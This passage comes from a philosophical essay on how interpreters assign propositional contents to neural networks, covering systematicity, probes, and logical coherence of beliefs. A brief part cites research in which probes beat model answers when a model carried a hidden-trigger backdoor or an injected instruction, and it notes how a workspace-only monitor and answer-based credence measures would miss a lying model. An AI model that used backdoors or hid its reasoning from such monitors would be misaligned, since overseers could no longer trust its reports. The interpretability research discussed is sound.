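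The word "Alice" occurs in four of the table's rows, but the machine only compares whole strings. We could replace each sentence with a serial number, both in the table and in the input, without changing anything else about the machine, so the parts belong to English and not to the table. Any interpreter risks mistaking the parts of a sentence for parts of a system's state, because interpreters have to write down the contents they ascribe in sentences, which have parts whether or not the system's states do. McCarthy made the same point when he refused to credit his thermostat with the concept *too cold*.

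### Maps, animals and nonsense

A system can pass Evans's tests without containing anything like sentences. A wall map with four labelled pins is one example. Moving Alice's pin from Laos to Peru changes only what the map represents about Alice, and a new fifth pin can immediately go in any country. The map therefore represents our sixteen propositions with separate parts for people and places. But the pins combine only with places. The map can't represent that Alice is a nurse, or that she lives in either Laos or Peru.

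If we treat the map's contents as sets of possible worlds, they have no parts to recombine, but the map's pins still vary independently. An interpreter who thinks of propositions as sets of worlds can therefore use systematicity as a constraint on vehicles, such as the map, even though it makes little sense as a constraint on the sets.

The Othello network's representation of the board would be a kind of map, with 64 squares that can each be black, white or empty. This suggests a test of the claim that the network believes there is a black disc on e4. That square is one of the four central squares that start with discs on them, and no legal move empties a square. If the network can represent that e4 is black and that f5 is empty, the Generality Constraint requires that it can also represent that e4 is empty, although it would never need to in a legal game. Researchers could look for the component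 that marks f5 as empty, substitute the corresponding component for e4, and see whether the network starts to treat e4 as a square where a disc could go. If it then predicted sensible moves for that impossible board, this would be good evidence that it has separate parts for squares and their contents. If its predictions became incoherent, its state for "e4 is black" would be less like a human thought than that description implies.

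Some animals may also recombine contents only within limits. Suppose a monkey keeps track of which members of its troop outrank which. For any two it knows, it can represent either as outranking the other. It also keeps track of where fruit is, but it cannot combine these abilities to represent, say, that one piece of fruit outranks another, or that the highest-ranking monkey is riper than a fig. On a strict reading of the Generality Constraint, we could not ascribe to it any thoughts about rank. That seems too harsh, because its representations recombine freely within the domain of rank, and this alone would rule out nearly all the assignments of contents to its states. Being told that the monkey represents rank would not mislead me if I were also told the limits on how it can recombine that content.

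A better policy is to state the range over which a system's contents recombine and to ascribe no more structure than that range supports. This makes having a concept a matter of degree. Evans might have disagreed, but the policy suits trained networks, which may be able to recombine contents about countries but not about numbers.

The monkey's missing thoughts are also close to nonsense, and it is unclear whether even people can think nonsense. They can think that Alice lives in Peru and that seven is prime, but can they think that Alice is prime? Evans made an exception for combinations whose predicate is of the wrong category for the subject. Others would say that "Alice is prime" is merely false, and that anyone who rejects it must have understood it. An interpreter of machines need not settle this, but must decide which combinations are exempt before testing a system. Otherwise any gap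 in the system's abilities could be excused as a category mistake. That excuse would not cover a system that can represent that the doctor treated the nurse but not that the nurse treated the doctor.

### Aizawa's objection

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa described a machine that has parts but an incomplete range, the reverse of the lookup table. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in an attack on present AI systems. The machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not "Mary loves John", "Jane loves John" or "Jane loves Mary". It builds its sentences from parts, and the meanings of the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of each sentence. Yet it can represent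 John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so compositional structure does not guarantee systematicity.

This damages Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because they favoured symbolic systems for explaining something that networks didn't. Their defenders can reply that a symbolic system recombines its parts by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that a grammar could bar some arrangements, but it would need an extra rule, making it more complex than one that allows them all. Aizawa thinks that an added hypothesis of this kind explains too little. He compares it with Ptolemy's account of why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy could add that their motions stay in line with the Sun's, but his theory would have worked just as well without the addition. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets can't appear opposite the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

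Allowing rules that apply to their own results does not help either. Suppose a system can write "John loves Mary" and can put "not" in front of any sentence. It can then write "not: John loves Mary" and go on adding negations, but it may still be unable to write "Mary loves John".

Anyone interpreting a particular network therefore needs to test separately whether its representations have reusable parts and which combinations of those parts it can form. The defenders' appeal to simplicity is little reassurance, because how simple a grammar looks to us does not determine whether a network learns it. A network trained on thousands of sentences about doctors treating nurses, and none about nurses treating doctors, might well end up like Aizawa's machine.

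Eponon and colleagues go further, arguing that present architectures are indifferent to systematicity and that language models struggle to recombine what they know as a result. But if an architecture permits both systematic and unsystematic networks, we can't tell from the architecture which kind training has produced. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They cite neural models' persistent difficulty with the ARC puzzles, which require a solver to infer an abstract rule from a few coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the first version of the puzzles. The score does not show that the model has systematic contents, but it removes one reason for thinking that it can't.

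According to Russin and colleagues, David Chalmers objected in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. Everyone agrees that a neural network can implement a symbolic system. If the basic features of networks prevented systematicity, symbolic systems running on networks would lack it too.

### Networks trained to recombine

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique, networks will either fail at tasks that require recombination or succeed only because they implement a symbolic system. Much of the later experimental work concerns the first possibility. The best-known attempt to refute it is an experiment that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in *Nature* in 2023.

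Their task used small invented languages in which some words stood for coloured discs and others were instructions for transforming the discs around them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means *repeat three times*, then "fep blicket" means three red discs. On each trial, a network received example phrases with their translations and had to translate a new phrase. Word meanings changed from trial to trial, so the network had to work them out from the examples. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, and the new phrase combined it with instruction words. A network that treated the words as separable parts should have translated the new phrase easily.

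Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer, the type of network used for language models, on many of these trials. They concluded that the trained network was at least as systematic as people, and that this result answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Two groups have since re-examined the trained networks. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the final test was less novel than it appeared. If we ignore which word goes with which colour or instruction, 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of instructions that had already occurred among the 100,000 training languages. The network might therefore have succeeded on those languages by recognising a familiar combination and filling in the new labels. When the group ran each test ten times, the network's success rates on its three worst languages were 41, 52 and 54 per cent. In the worst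 of these languages, it confused a word for *twice* with a word for *three times*, apparently because the only example of the first word also contained the second.

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's examples and generated 100 new phrases to translate, trying every pairing of words with colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every pairing, got 25 wrong under every pairing, and got the other 24 wrong under only some. They looked closely at phrases of the form "*x* surround *y* after *z* thrice". The network succeeded when the new colour word filled all three places. When a familiar colour word filled the first place and the new one filled the other two, it gave the intended answer for only 1,993 of 4,320 pairings, or 46 per cent. The phrase is ambiguous, and also accepting the answer that fits the other reading raises the figure to 70 per cent. At Lake's suggestion,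 they also shuffled the order of the examples, which raised the two figures to about 64 and 86 per cent.

The network's accuracy even depended on which colour was new. With the examples in their original order, it gave the intended answer 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 per cent of the time when it was yellow. The experimenters could have given any colour any name, so a system with a separable component for colour should have done equally well with both.

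Another of their experiments reveals more about content. The training languages had included instructions to repeat something between two and eight times. The network could not learn an instruction to repeat it nine times, or to leave it as it was. That might be just a limit on its range. But when Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network without any instructions whose outputs were four discs long, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times either, although it had practised with three and five. This gap counts against describing a state of the network as representing *repeat n times*, with a component for the number. The network seems to have acquired something more like a separate routine for each length.

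The other failures are harder to interpret, because a system can have the right contents and still make mistakes in using them. People who understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" may stumble over a variant when tired, and linguists do not conclude that they lack the thought. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider the reply that a network need only be as systematic as people are in practice. They strongly suspect that people would do better on the new phrases but concede that nobody has tested this. They also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn were not asking for imitation of human behaviour.

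Russin and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that modern networks have plausibly overcome the charge that they can't reproduce human recombination. They suggest that huge amounts of varied text may train language models much as Lake and Baroni trained their network. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, though that model is now several generations old.

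The dispute is mainly about performance, which is weaker evidence about content than either side's conclusions might suggest. Lake and Baroni tested their network's behavior but did not look for the components that would explain it. A network could score well by using a very large lookup table, or score badly because later processing mishandles the separate parts it does have. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if a network succeeded by implementing a symbolic system, this would be a defeat for anyone who hoped that networks would offer a new theory of the mind. But it would be very useful to an interpreter, because the network would have parts to which we could assign contents.

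### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) investigates whether a network has such parts by examining the activations of the language model Tulu-2-13b. The model read passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so every passage made six simple propositions true. The researchers wanted to recover these propositions from the activations.

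Their method relies on an earlier discovery by Feng and Steinhardt about how models keep track of what goes with what. Suppose the passage is "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." The activations at the four important words are roughly sums of two components:

- Alice: *f*(Alice) + *b*₀
- Laos: *f*(Laos) + *c*₀
- Bob: *f*(Bob) + *b*₁
- Peru: *f*(Peru) + *c*₁

The *f* component depends on the word, and the other component depends on which pair the word belongs to, with *b*₀ matching *c*₀ and *b*₁ matching *c*₁. If researchers add *b*₁ − *b*₀ to the activation for Alice and *b*₀ − *b*₁ to the activation for Bob, the model responds as if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos.

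Feng and colleagues trained separate probes to recognise names, countries, occupations and foods. To learn which activations belonged together, they first shifted the pairing components to their midpoints, so that the model gave Laos and Peru equal probability when asked where Alice lived. They then calculated which pairs of directions would raise the probability of the right answer above one half, given a small push to the names' activations in one direction and to the countries' in another. These directions define a small "binding subspace", in which activations that belong together are similar. The complete method finds the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage, then matches each country, occupation and food to the name whose activation is most similar in this subspace.

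The researchers trained the probes on plain template sentences, then tested them on the same kinds of facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, the number of propositions on both the probes' list and the correct list divided by the number on either. (Finding five of six propositions and adding a false one would score 5/7, or about 0.71.) The probes scored within 10 per cent of what the researchers got by questioning the model directly. To test whether the model uses the binding subspace, they swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in it, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the model swapped the two people's attributes. The subspace, which they had found using passages about two people, also worked in passages about three.

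This bears on content in a way the disc experiments do not, because the component for Laos is the same whoever lives there. Researchers can move it from one person to another, and the answers change to match the new pairing. We assumed components of this kind when we cut 2.1 × 10¹³ assignments to 576, and the lookup table has none.

The propositions decoded by the probes also matched the passage more closely than the model's own answers did in three situations designed to make it answer badly. In one, the text contained a hidden instruction to do something else. In another, the model had been trained to give wrong answers in response to a secret trigger, and in the third it was prone to gender stereotypes about occupations. An interpreter who relied only on the answers would have ascribed the wrong contents.

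The formula *LivesIn(Alice, Laos)*, however, comes from the researchers. In their experiment, each type of attribute goes with only one relation, so the method infers "lives in" from the presence of a country, without looking for a component that represents living somewhere. If the passage said that Alice had fled from Laos, the method would have no other relation to report. The binding components may only record that Alice and Laos came first in the passage and Bob and Peru came second. Chalmers welcomes the method because it uses the structure of propositions, so researchers don't need to train a new probe for each one, but he considers it still highly regimented and far from open-ended.

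### Who did what to whom

The similarity between two activations is also symmetric, so it can show that Alice and Bob belong together but not which of them hired the other. Feng and colleagues named the representation of such roles as a task for later work. Roles matter most when they make a thought alarming. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts.

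They tested three recent models, Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3, on 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences varied in word order and grammatical construction, so a probe could not identify who acted just from who was mentioned first. Probes trained on the models' full activations identified the roles with about 0.98 accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5.

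A small part of the activations, which some researchers have proposed as a "verbalizable workspace", can be translated into words and so might reveal a model's unspoken thoughts. When the probes used this part alone, their accuracy was only 0.57 to 0.59, slightly worse than with a random part of the same size. The models had information about who did what to whom, but a monitor that read only the translatable part would get little more than a list of concepts.

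Even the 0.98 needs careful interpretation, because these probes were trained and tested on sentences about the same pair of people. A probe might distinguish "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor" without detecting a component for *the one who acts* that would apply equally well to a teacher or a driver. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two of the pairs and tested them on a third, accuracy at the last word of the sentence fell to 0.28. This is well below chance, which suggests that the probes detected a difference between the sentences but usually classified it the wrong way round. They attribute this to the set-up of the test, not to the models. Accuracy at the word for the person was higher, but still only between 0.59 and 0.64. These data are therefore strong evidence that the models distinguish the two sentences in each pair, but only weak evidence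 of a role component that recombines with new people.

Interventions gave mixed results as well. The researchers removed the ten most active directions of the workspace at the word for the person. In the larger Gemma model, this lowered accuracy about roles from 0.99 to 0.74 but largely preserved memory for the people's professions, and removing a random part of the same size did almost no damage. In Qwen the same operation made little difference, and in the smaller Gemma model it damaged memory for professions too. The researchers also tried to reverse the roles by pushing the activations, but this changed the roles no more than irrelevant pushes did. A separate check suggested that their edits may have been too weak.

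Feng and colleagues also left open how models represent things that change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines this with texts about objects in numbered boxes whose contents change. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B did not find a consistent representation of the whole arrangement in its activations at the last word. An overly strict measure doesn't explain this result. The scoring could in fact overstate the probes' accuracy, because most objects are absent from most boxes and a probe that always answered "not present" would often be right. The model may still be able to say where an object is, such as a peach, by going back over the earlier text and working out the answer when asked. In that case, there might be no state that carries the proposition that the peach is in Box 3 before the question arrives, and until then we could ascribe at most a dispositional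 belief.

When an object moves, a system must also give up its old belief about where the object was. Suppose the peach moves from Box 1 to Box 3. A system with separate components for the peach and for each box can represent the peach as being in either box, which is all the Generality Constraint requires. A system that still believed the peach was in Box 1 after coming to believe it was in Box 3 would satisfy the constraint equally well.

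## Implication, or contents that follow from one another

A peach can't be in two boxes at once, so a system that believes the peach is in Box 3 while still believing it is in Box 1 has made a logical mistake. Under the implication constraint, frequent mistakes of this kind count against our ascriptions. If we interpret one state as "the peach is in Box 3" and another as "the peach is in Box 1", the second should tend to disappear when the first appears. If it never does, we have probably misinterpreted one of them.

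### From consistency to probability

For beliefs, we can build up the constraint in four steps:

- Consistency: the system does not believe both *p* and *not-p*.
- Negation: if it has a view about *p*, it believes *not-p* exactly when it rejects *p*.
- Conjunction: it believes *p and q* exactly when it believes *p* and believes *q*.
- Closure: it believes whatever its beliefs jointly entail.

Closure includes the rule for conjunction but requires much more. Anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic and satisfied closure would believe every theorem that follows from them.

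Degrees of belief, or credences, need a different version of the implication constraint. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines probabilism as the view that credences should satisfy the axioms of probability. Each credence must lie between 0 and 1, a logical truth must get 1, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. A credence of 0.7 in rain therefore requires a credence of 0.3 in no rain, and if *p* entails *q*, the credence in *q* must be at least as high as the credence in *p*.

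The graded version sets a weaker requirement for conjunctions. Someone who is 0.9 confident of each of ten independent claims should be only about 0.35 confident that all ten are true. If 0.9 is enough for belief, she believes each claim and is right not to believe the conjunction. An interpreter who applied the rule for full belief would wrongly count this as an error.

Many implications depend on the meanings of words like "left" and "right" rather than on logical words like "and" and "not". Philosophers call such implications material. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" express the same state of affairs, although no rule of formal logic connects them. In Othello, "e4 is black" materially excludes "e4 is empty". Herrmann and Levinstein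 also require a representation of belief to be rich, meaning that if it covers two sentences, it should also cover their logical combinations.

The constraint is useful partly because we can often test it without knowing what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is either even or odd, though nobody knows which. If a system has a credence of 0.8 that the number is even and 0.7 that it is odd, we can tell that something is wrong with its credences or with our way of measuring them.

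### Counting what remains

In Othello, the central squares e4 and d5 are never empty. Let *p* be the proposition that e4 is black and *q* the proposition that d5 is black, and treat the two colours as independent. There are then four possible worlds: both discs are black, only e4 is, only d5 is, or neither is. Each proposition corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. A set can include or omit each of the four worlds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions, including one true in every world and one true in none.

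Suppose a system has sixteen states, one for each of sixteen propositions. By observing and altering the states, we have learned which ones the system treats as negations or conjunctions of others, but not what any of them is about. If any one-to-one assignment of propositions to states is allowed, there are 16! possibilities, as there were for the sixteen sentences about Alice and her friends.

Now we require that a state the system treats as the negation of another gets the opposite proposition, and that a state it treats as a conjunction gets the worlds its two conjuncts share. Four of the states are as specific as they can be without contradiction, since each settles the colour of both discs. Matching these to the four worlds determines the contents of the other twelve. There are 4! = 24 ways to match them, so the logical requirements leave only one assignment in every 870 billion.

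We could also require the system's beliefs to be true. Suppose both discs are black and the system has a view about everything. Its most specific belief must then mean that both are black, which leaves 3! = 6 ways to match the other three specific states. Across these six, the two states that really carry *p* and *q* can be assigned any two of the propositions "e4 is black", "d5 is black" and "the two discs match", in either order. So even if we require valid inferences and true beliefs, the state that is really about d5 could still be interpreted as being about whether the discs match. The system's inferences would all still be valid, because if e4 is black and the discs match, d5 is black.

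If we drop the requirement of truth and instead settle in some other way that the first state means "e4 is black", four assignments remain, because the second state could mean that d5 is black, that d5 is white, that the discs match or that they differ. If we settle both, only one assignment remains.

| What we require of the assignment | Assignments left |
| --- | --- |
| One proposition for each state | 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ |
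| Negation and conjunction preserved | 24 |
| The same, and beliefs true | 6 |
| Negation and conjunction preserved, content of *p* fixed | 4 |
| Negation and conjunction preserved, contents of *p* and *q* fixed | 1 |

Implication therefore lets us work out many contents from a few that we already know. Two fixed contents settle sixteen, and three settle 256, because three independent sentences give eight worlds and 2⁸ propositions. But implication doesn't provide the first few contents. The table also makes implication look more informative than it is, since we only considered propositions about two discs. Two coins in Lima can also be heads or tails independently, so sixteen propositions about the coins would fit the system's logic just as well. We could rule out the coins by showing that the system's states change with the board and not with the coins, but this would be evidence from correlation,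 not from logic.

Material implications add structure, but they don't determine what the states are about either. Suppose the square e4 can be *black*, *white* or *empty*, and each condition excludes the other two. There are eight propositions about these conditions and 8! = 40,320 ways to assign them to eight states. Six of these assignments preserve the logical relations, one for each way of permuting the three conditions. Similarly, the implications that link "left of" to "right of" also link "above" to "below" and "earlier than" to "later than".

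Implication between contents also doesn't settle which attitude a system takes toward them. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is too weak to identify beliefs because properties other than being believed also satisfy it, such as being true at some particular possible world, being believed by most Westerners, or being true and easy to verify. The propositions true at any one world are consistent and closed under entailment, however different from ours the world is, so a system that kept careful track of what was true in a fantasy could pass every logical test without believing any of it. What most Westerners believe is only roughly coherent, since 60 per cent of them might believe *p* and 60 per cent *q*, but only 20 per cent both. That is still enough to pass if we require real beliefs to be only roughly coherent.

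### When closure comes free

Some definitions of content guarantee that every system satisfies the constraint. On the correlational definition that Fagin, Halpern and Vardi used for machines, a state carries *p* when *p* is true in every possible situation in which the state occurs. If a state carries *p*, and *p* entails *q*, then *q* is also true in every situation in which the state occurs, so the state carries *q* too. By the same reasoning, a state that carries *p* and carries *q* also carries the conjunction *p and q*. No possible state carries both *p* and *not-p*, because both cannot be true in the same situation.

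A closed thermostat switch therefore meets the constraint perfectly. It carries the information that the room is below 20 degrees, that the room is below 20 degrees or Paris is in France, and that Fermat's Last Theorem holds, since the theorem is true in every situation. This is not evidence that the thermostat reasons, since a frozen puddle meets the constraint equally well.

The same thing happens if we describe a subject's beliefs by listing the worlds she has not ruled out, and count her as believing whatever is true in all of them. Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 logic of belief works this way. If *p* is true in all the remaining worlds, so is everything *p* entails. Closure is built into the model, so we learn nothing about the subject by finding that she satisfies it.

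The constraint has force only if we can find out about one content without settling the others. The contents might have separate vehicles, or we might have a separate test for each. Suppose researchers train one probe to detect when e4 is black and another to detect when it is empty. Both probes could give a positive result for the same position, so it is a discovery if they never do in thousands of positions. But a single probe that must output exactly one of black, white or empty will never classify e4 as both black and empty, whatever is going on inside the network.

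Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence for language models avoids this trap, though a small change would bring it back. They would ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of assenting, then do the same for dissenting. The model's credence in *p* is

assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If assent gets 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive answers the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.75. To find the credence in *not-p*, we put a new question to the model, "Is it the case that *not-p*?" The result might be 0.25, as probability theory demands, or it might be 0.6. If we had simply used dissent from the first question, the two credences would have been 0.75 and 0.25 by arithmetic, and the test would have been worthless. (The definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it would not work for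 a model that had learned to lie.)

Some guarantees of consistency, however, come from how a representation is built rather than from definitions. A wall map with only one pin for Alice can't show her in both Laos and Peru. A map with two pins for her could, so an interpreter has to examine the map to learn whether it has this guarantee.

### How much logic to require

If having beliefs required believing everything that follows from them, nobody would have any. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hoek observes in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that an ideally rational person would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on seeing it and would have no reason to buy a calculator. It would be absurd to deny that a network believes e4 is black just because it has not drawn every conclusion that follows.

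If we demand no closure at all, ascription becomes too easy again, because we can call any state "e4 is black" if it needn't exclude "e4 is empty" or lead to anything else. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Davidson even said that beliefs which cohere with no others would not really be beliefs.

The obvious compromise, requiring only easy inferences, fails because easy inferences can be chained. If a subject believes everything that is one easy step from her beliefs, she also believes everything one easy step from that, and so on until she believes the remotest theorem. Hoek instead counts only inferences that take no effort, such as going from a conjunction to one of its parts. Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped already believes that tigers are. Repeating this step never reaches a remote conclusion, because the parts of a part were already parts of the original conjunction.

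Even this small requirement causes trouble if propositions are sets of worlds. In Hoek's example, Joe believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each but has not worked out that this makes 156 eggs. The worlds in which there are thirteen such cartons are exactly the worlds in which there are thirteen such cartons *and* 156 eggs, so on the set model Joe already believes that conjunction. If he must also believe its parts, he believes that there are 156 eggs.

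The argument works for any entailment, since whenever *p* entails *q*, *p* is true in the same worlds as the conjunction *p and q*. We therefore have to give up the set model, deny that people believe the parts of the conjunctions they believe, or accept full closure under entailment. The set model cannot distinguish the entailments we see at once from those we miss. Structured propositions allow this distinction but don't determine where to draw it. Hoek notes that someone who believes it is 8:30 pm seems also to believe it is evening, but the two sentences share no structure that would explain this.

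### Subjects who miss a consequence

Any acceptable compromise must let Joe keep his belief about the cartons without believing that there are 156 eggs. It should also account for another of Hoek's cases, in which Joe knows that he must go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but has not connected these facts. He looks in his diary, finds nothing for Wednesday evening, and comes to believe that he is free.

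The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed in 1986 that we require only minimal rationality. A minimally rational subject generally sees the direct consequences of her beliefs, avoids blatant contradictions, and makes straightforward inferences when she needs them, but the harder an inference is, the less likely she is to make it. This fits the egg example. Multiplying thirteen by twelve takes some effort, so Joe need not have done it, but we should expect him to do it if a customer asks for 150 eggs. The proposal also fits the party example, provided that his inconsistency is not blatant. In both cases we rely on knowing roughly what people find difficult. We know much less about which inferences are difficult for a trained network, and if we count an inference as difficult because the network fails to make it, we can excuse any failure. Cherniak's proposal constrains what we ascribe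 to a network only if we measure difficulty on some inferences and use the results to predict which others the network will make.

Robert Stalnaker, who favoured the set model, suggested that a person's beliefs may be divided into fragments. Each fragment is consistent and closed, but a person need not combine them. Joe could have his belief about the party in one fragment and his belief about the date of Sarah's birthday in another, so neither contains the conclusion that he is busy on Wednesday. He can then also believe that he is free that day, until something makes him combine the fragments.

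Fragmentation explains the egg case less well, because Joe's belief about the cartons entails the number of eggs by itself, so dividing his beliefs from one another doesn't help. Stalnaker's reply to mathematical cases of this kind was that the person lacks information about sentences. Joe might not know that "there are 156 eggs" expresses a proposition he already believes. That may be true of Joe, but the reply doesn't help with a system that uses no sentences. Fragmentation also needs a limit on the number of fragments, because if every belief has its own fragment, no belief has to be consistent with any other. To claim that a network's beliefs are fragmented, we should be able to show that the same division explains several of its failures, or that changing one belief affects others in its fragment but not those outside it.

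Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, builds up a subject's beliefs from the bottom. Dennett's interpreter starts with a perfect reasoner and later makes allowances for the subject's limits. Jago objects that the interpreter has no satisfactory way to decide how much to allow. The interpreter would predict, for example, that a chess player with a winning line will find it, even when he has little time and can look only a few moves ahead.

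Jago's interpreter starts instead with beliefs that observation alone supports, then adds conclusions one inference at a time, using rules that she expects the subject to use. The possible lines of reasoning form a tree. She finds the beliefs needed to explain a piece of behaviour, counts the steps required to reach them, and calls this number δ. She then credits the subject with every conclusion that some line of reasoning reaches within δ steps. This ascription can be tested. If she needs a five-step conclusion to explain one action, she must also credit the subject with the other five-step conclusions, and the subject may turn out to lack some of them.

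On this account, Joe may lack the belief that there are 156 eggs if reaching it takes five steps of reasoning and we need only three to explain everything else he does. But if Joe does harder sums at work, we have to credit him with the belief even though he has never worked it out. Jago would not object, because he counts as beliefs whatever a subject could assent to with the time and memory available. Without such a criterion, hardly anyone would count as believing that there are no elephants dancing in the room. Still, the criterion makes it harder to distinguish having a belief from being able to form one, which matters if a network works out where the peach is only when somebody asks.

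The number of steps also depends on which rules we list. If any valid inference counts as a single step, a subject can reach any consequence in one. Using a standard set of rules that includes inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", Jago counts seven steps to the principle that lets us infer *not-p* from *not-q* and the same conditional. He suggests using a program's own rules where it has them, but nobody has such a list for a trained network. A single number of steps also doesn't fit a mathematician who reasons brilliantly about her own field but no better than most people about everyday subjects. Jago handles this case by excluding irrelevant lines of reasoning, which is sensible but gives the interpreter another number to adjust.

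Hoek proposes that beliefs are answers to questions. Someone who thinks it is 8:30 pm has an answer to the question of what time it is, and this also answers whether it is evening. King William believed that he could avoid war with France but not that he could avoid nuclear war with France. On Hoek's account, we can say that he lacked the concepts to ask about nuclear war. We miss other consequences because the question that would reveal them is too big or doesn't occur to us. Beliefs are connected by the questions they share, rather than kept in separate compartments. The account explains why we recognize some consequences more easily than others, without giving propositions a sentence-like structure. But an interpreter would face the new problem of finding out which questions a network's states answer.

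### Bad reasoning or a bad ascription

All these proposals allow believers to reason imperfectly, so a failed inference could mean either that a system violates norms of reasoning that apply to it or that those norms don't apply. Hofweber and colleagues call the first kind of system irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, and the second arational, like a toaster. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text doesn't have to be coherent, because it is supposed to match its training text, which contradicts itself. Further training for truthfulness can change this, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

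I think this is a good argument about what we may criticise a model for, but it does not justify an interpreter's readings. If the states we read as "e4 is black" and "e4 is empty" regularly occur together, and each has the same effects with the other as without it, our readings are doubtful whatever the network was trained to do.

### Which implications matter

According to inferentialist theories, which Chalmers counts among theories that explain content by use, what a state represents depends on the inferences the system makes from it. The well-known objection is that this leads to holism, the view that each content depends on all the others. In Othello, a disc in a corner such as a1 can never change colour. An expert who sees a black disc on a1 therefore infers that it will be black at the end of the game, and a beginner does not. If every inference contributes to content, the two players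 do not share the belief that a1 is black. Likewise, a network that learned that corner discs are permanent would lose its old belief about a1, and any other belief inferentially linked to a1 would change too.

Worse, it becomes hard to see how a system could ever reason badly. If it passes from "a1 is black" to "a1 will soon be white", we could say that the first state meant something else, from which the second does follow.

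We might reply that a belief's content depends on only a few inferences. Perhaps anyone who believes a1 is black must also believe it isn't empty, but need not know that corners are permanent. This works well for logical words, since it is hard to see what "and" could mean to someone who refused to infer *p* from *p and q*. It works less well for "Laos". Someone who mistakenly thinks Laos has a coastline is still thinking about Laos, and the same seems true of someone who is wrong about almost any other single fact about the country. Quine doubted that there was any principled way to separate inferences that belong to a meaning from those that merely reflect beliefs about the world.

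Another reply is that two systems need only have similar contents, and that the beginner's inferences are similar enough to the expert's. But before we can say that both infer "a1 is not empty", we must match the beginner's state with that content to the expert's. We could match all their states at once, choosing the pairing under which the most inferences agree. As the 24 assignments showed, several pairings may make equally many inferences agree.

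The best reply for an interpreter is that inferences are evidence about content, not part of it. Lewis and McCarthy both judged an assignment of beliefs as a whole, by how well it fitted. On this approach, the expert and the beginner can both believe the proposition that is true in exactly those positions with a black disc on a1. The beginner's missing inference makes the ascription fit slightly less well but does not change its content. Ties to the world, as well as inferences, may help make the best-fitting assignment correct, as in the theories Chalmers mentions that explain perception by the information it carries and abstract thought by its use.

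Before testing a network, we should list the implications to test and decide how far its inferences may depart from them. If we wait until it has inferred "a1 is empty" from "a1 is black", we can call it either a poor reasoner with a belief about a black disc or a good reasoner with a belief about something else, and we can't tell which from its inferences alone.

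## Whether language models respect implication

Negation is the easiest implication to test in a language model, because adding "not" to a statement is usually enough to negate it. A model that believes the earth orbits the sun should reject the statement that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. Researchers have looked for this kind of consistency in models' answers and activations, and in what else changes when they alter one of a model's beliefs.

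A model may fail these tests because it lacks the belief or because the researchers measured something else. The belief may also be fragmented, as Stalnaker suggested people's beliefs are, so that the model uses it in some contexts but not in others.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used negation to search a model's activations for what the model believes. They reasoned that few things in a model besides truth would reverse between a statement and its negation. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both texts. To remove the most obvious difference between the two sets of activations, which comes from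 the answer word itself, they subtract each set's average from every activation in that set.

They then train a probe to convert each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. Call the two numbers for a question *p*⁺ (for "Yes") and *p*⁻ (for "No"). Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

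The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

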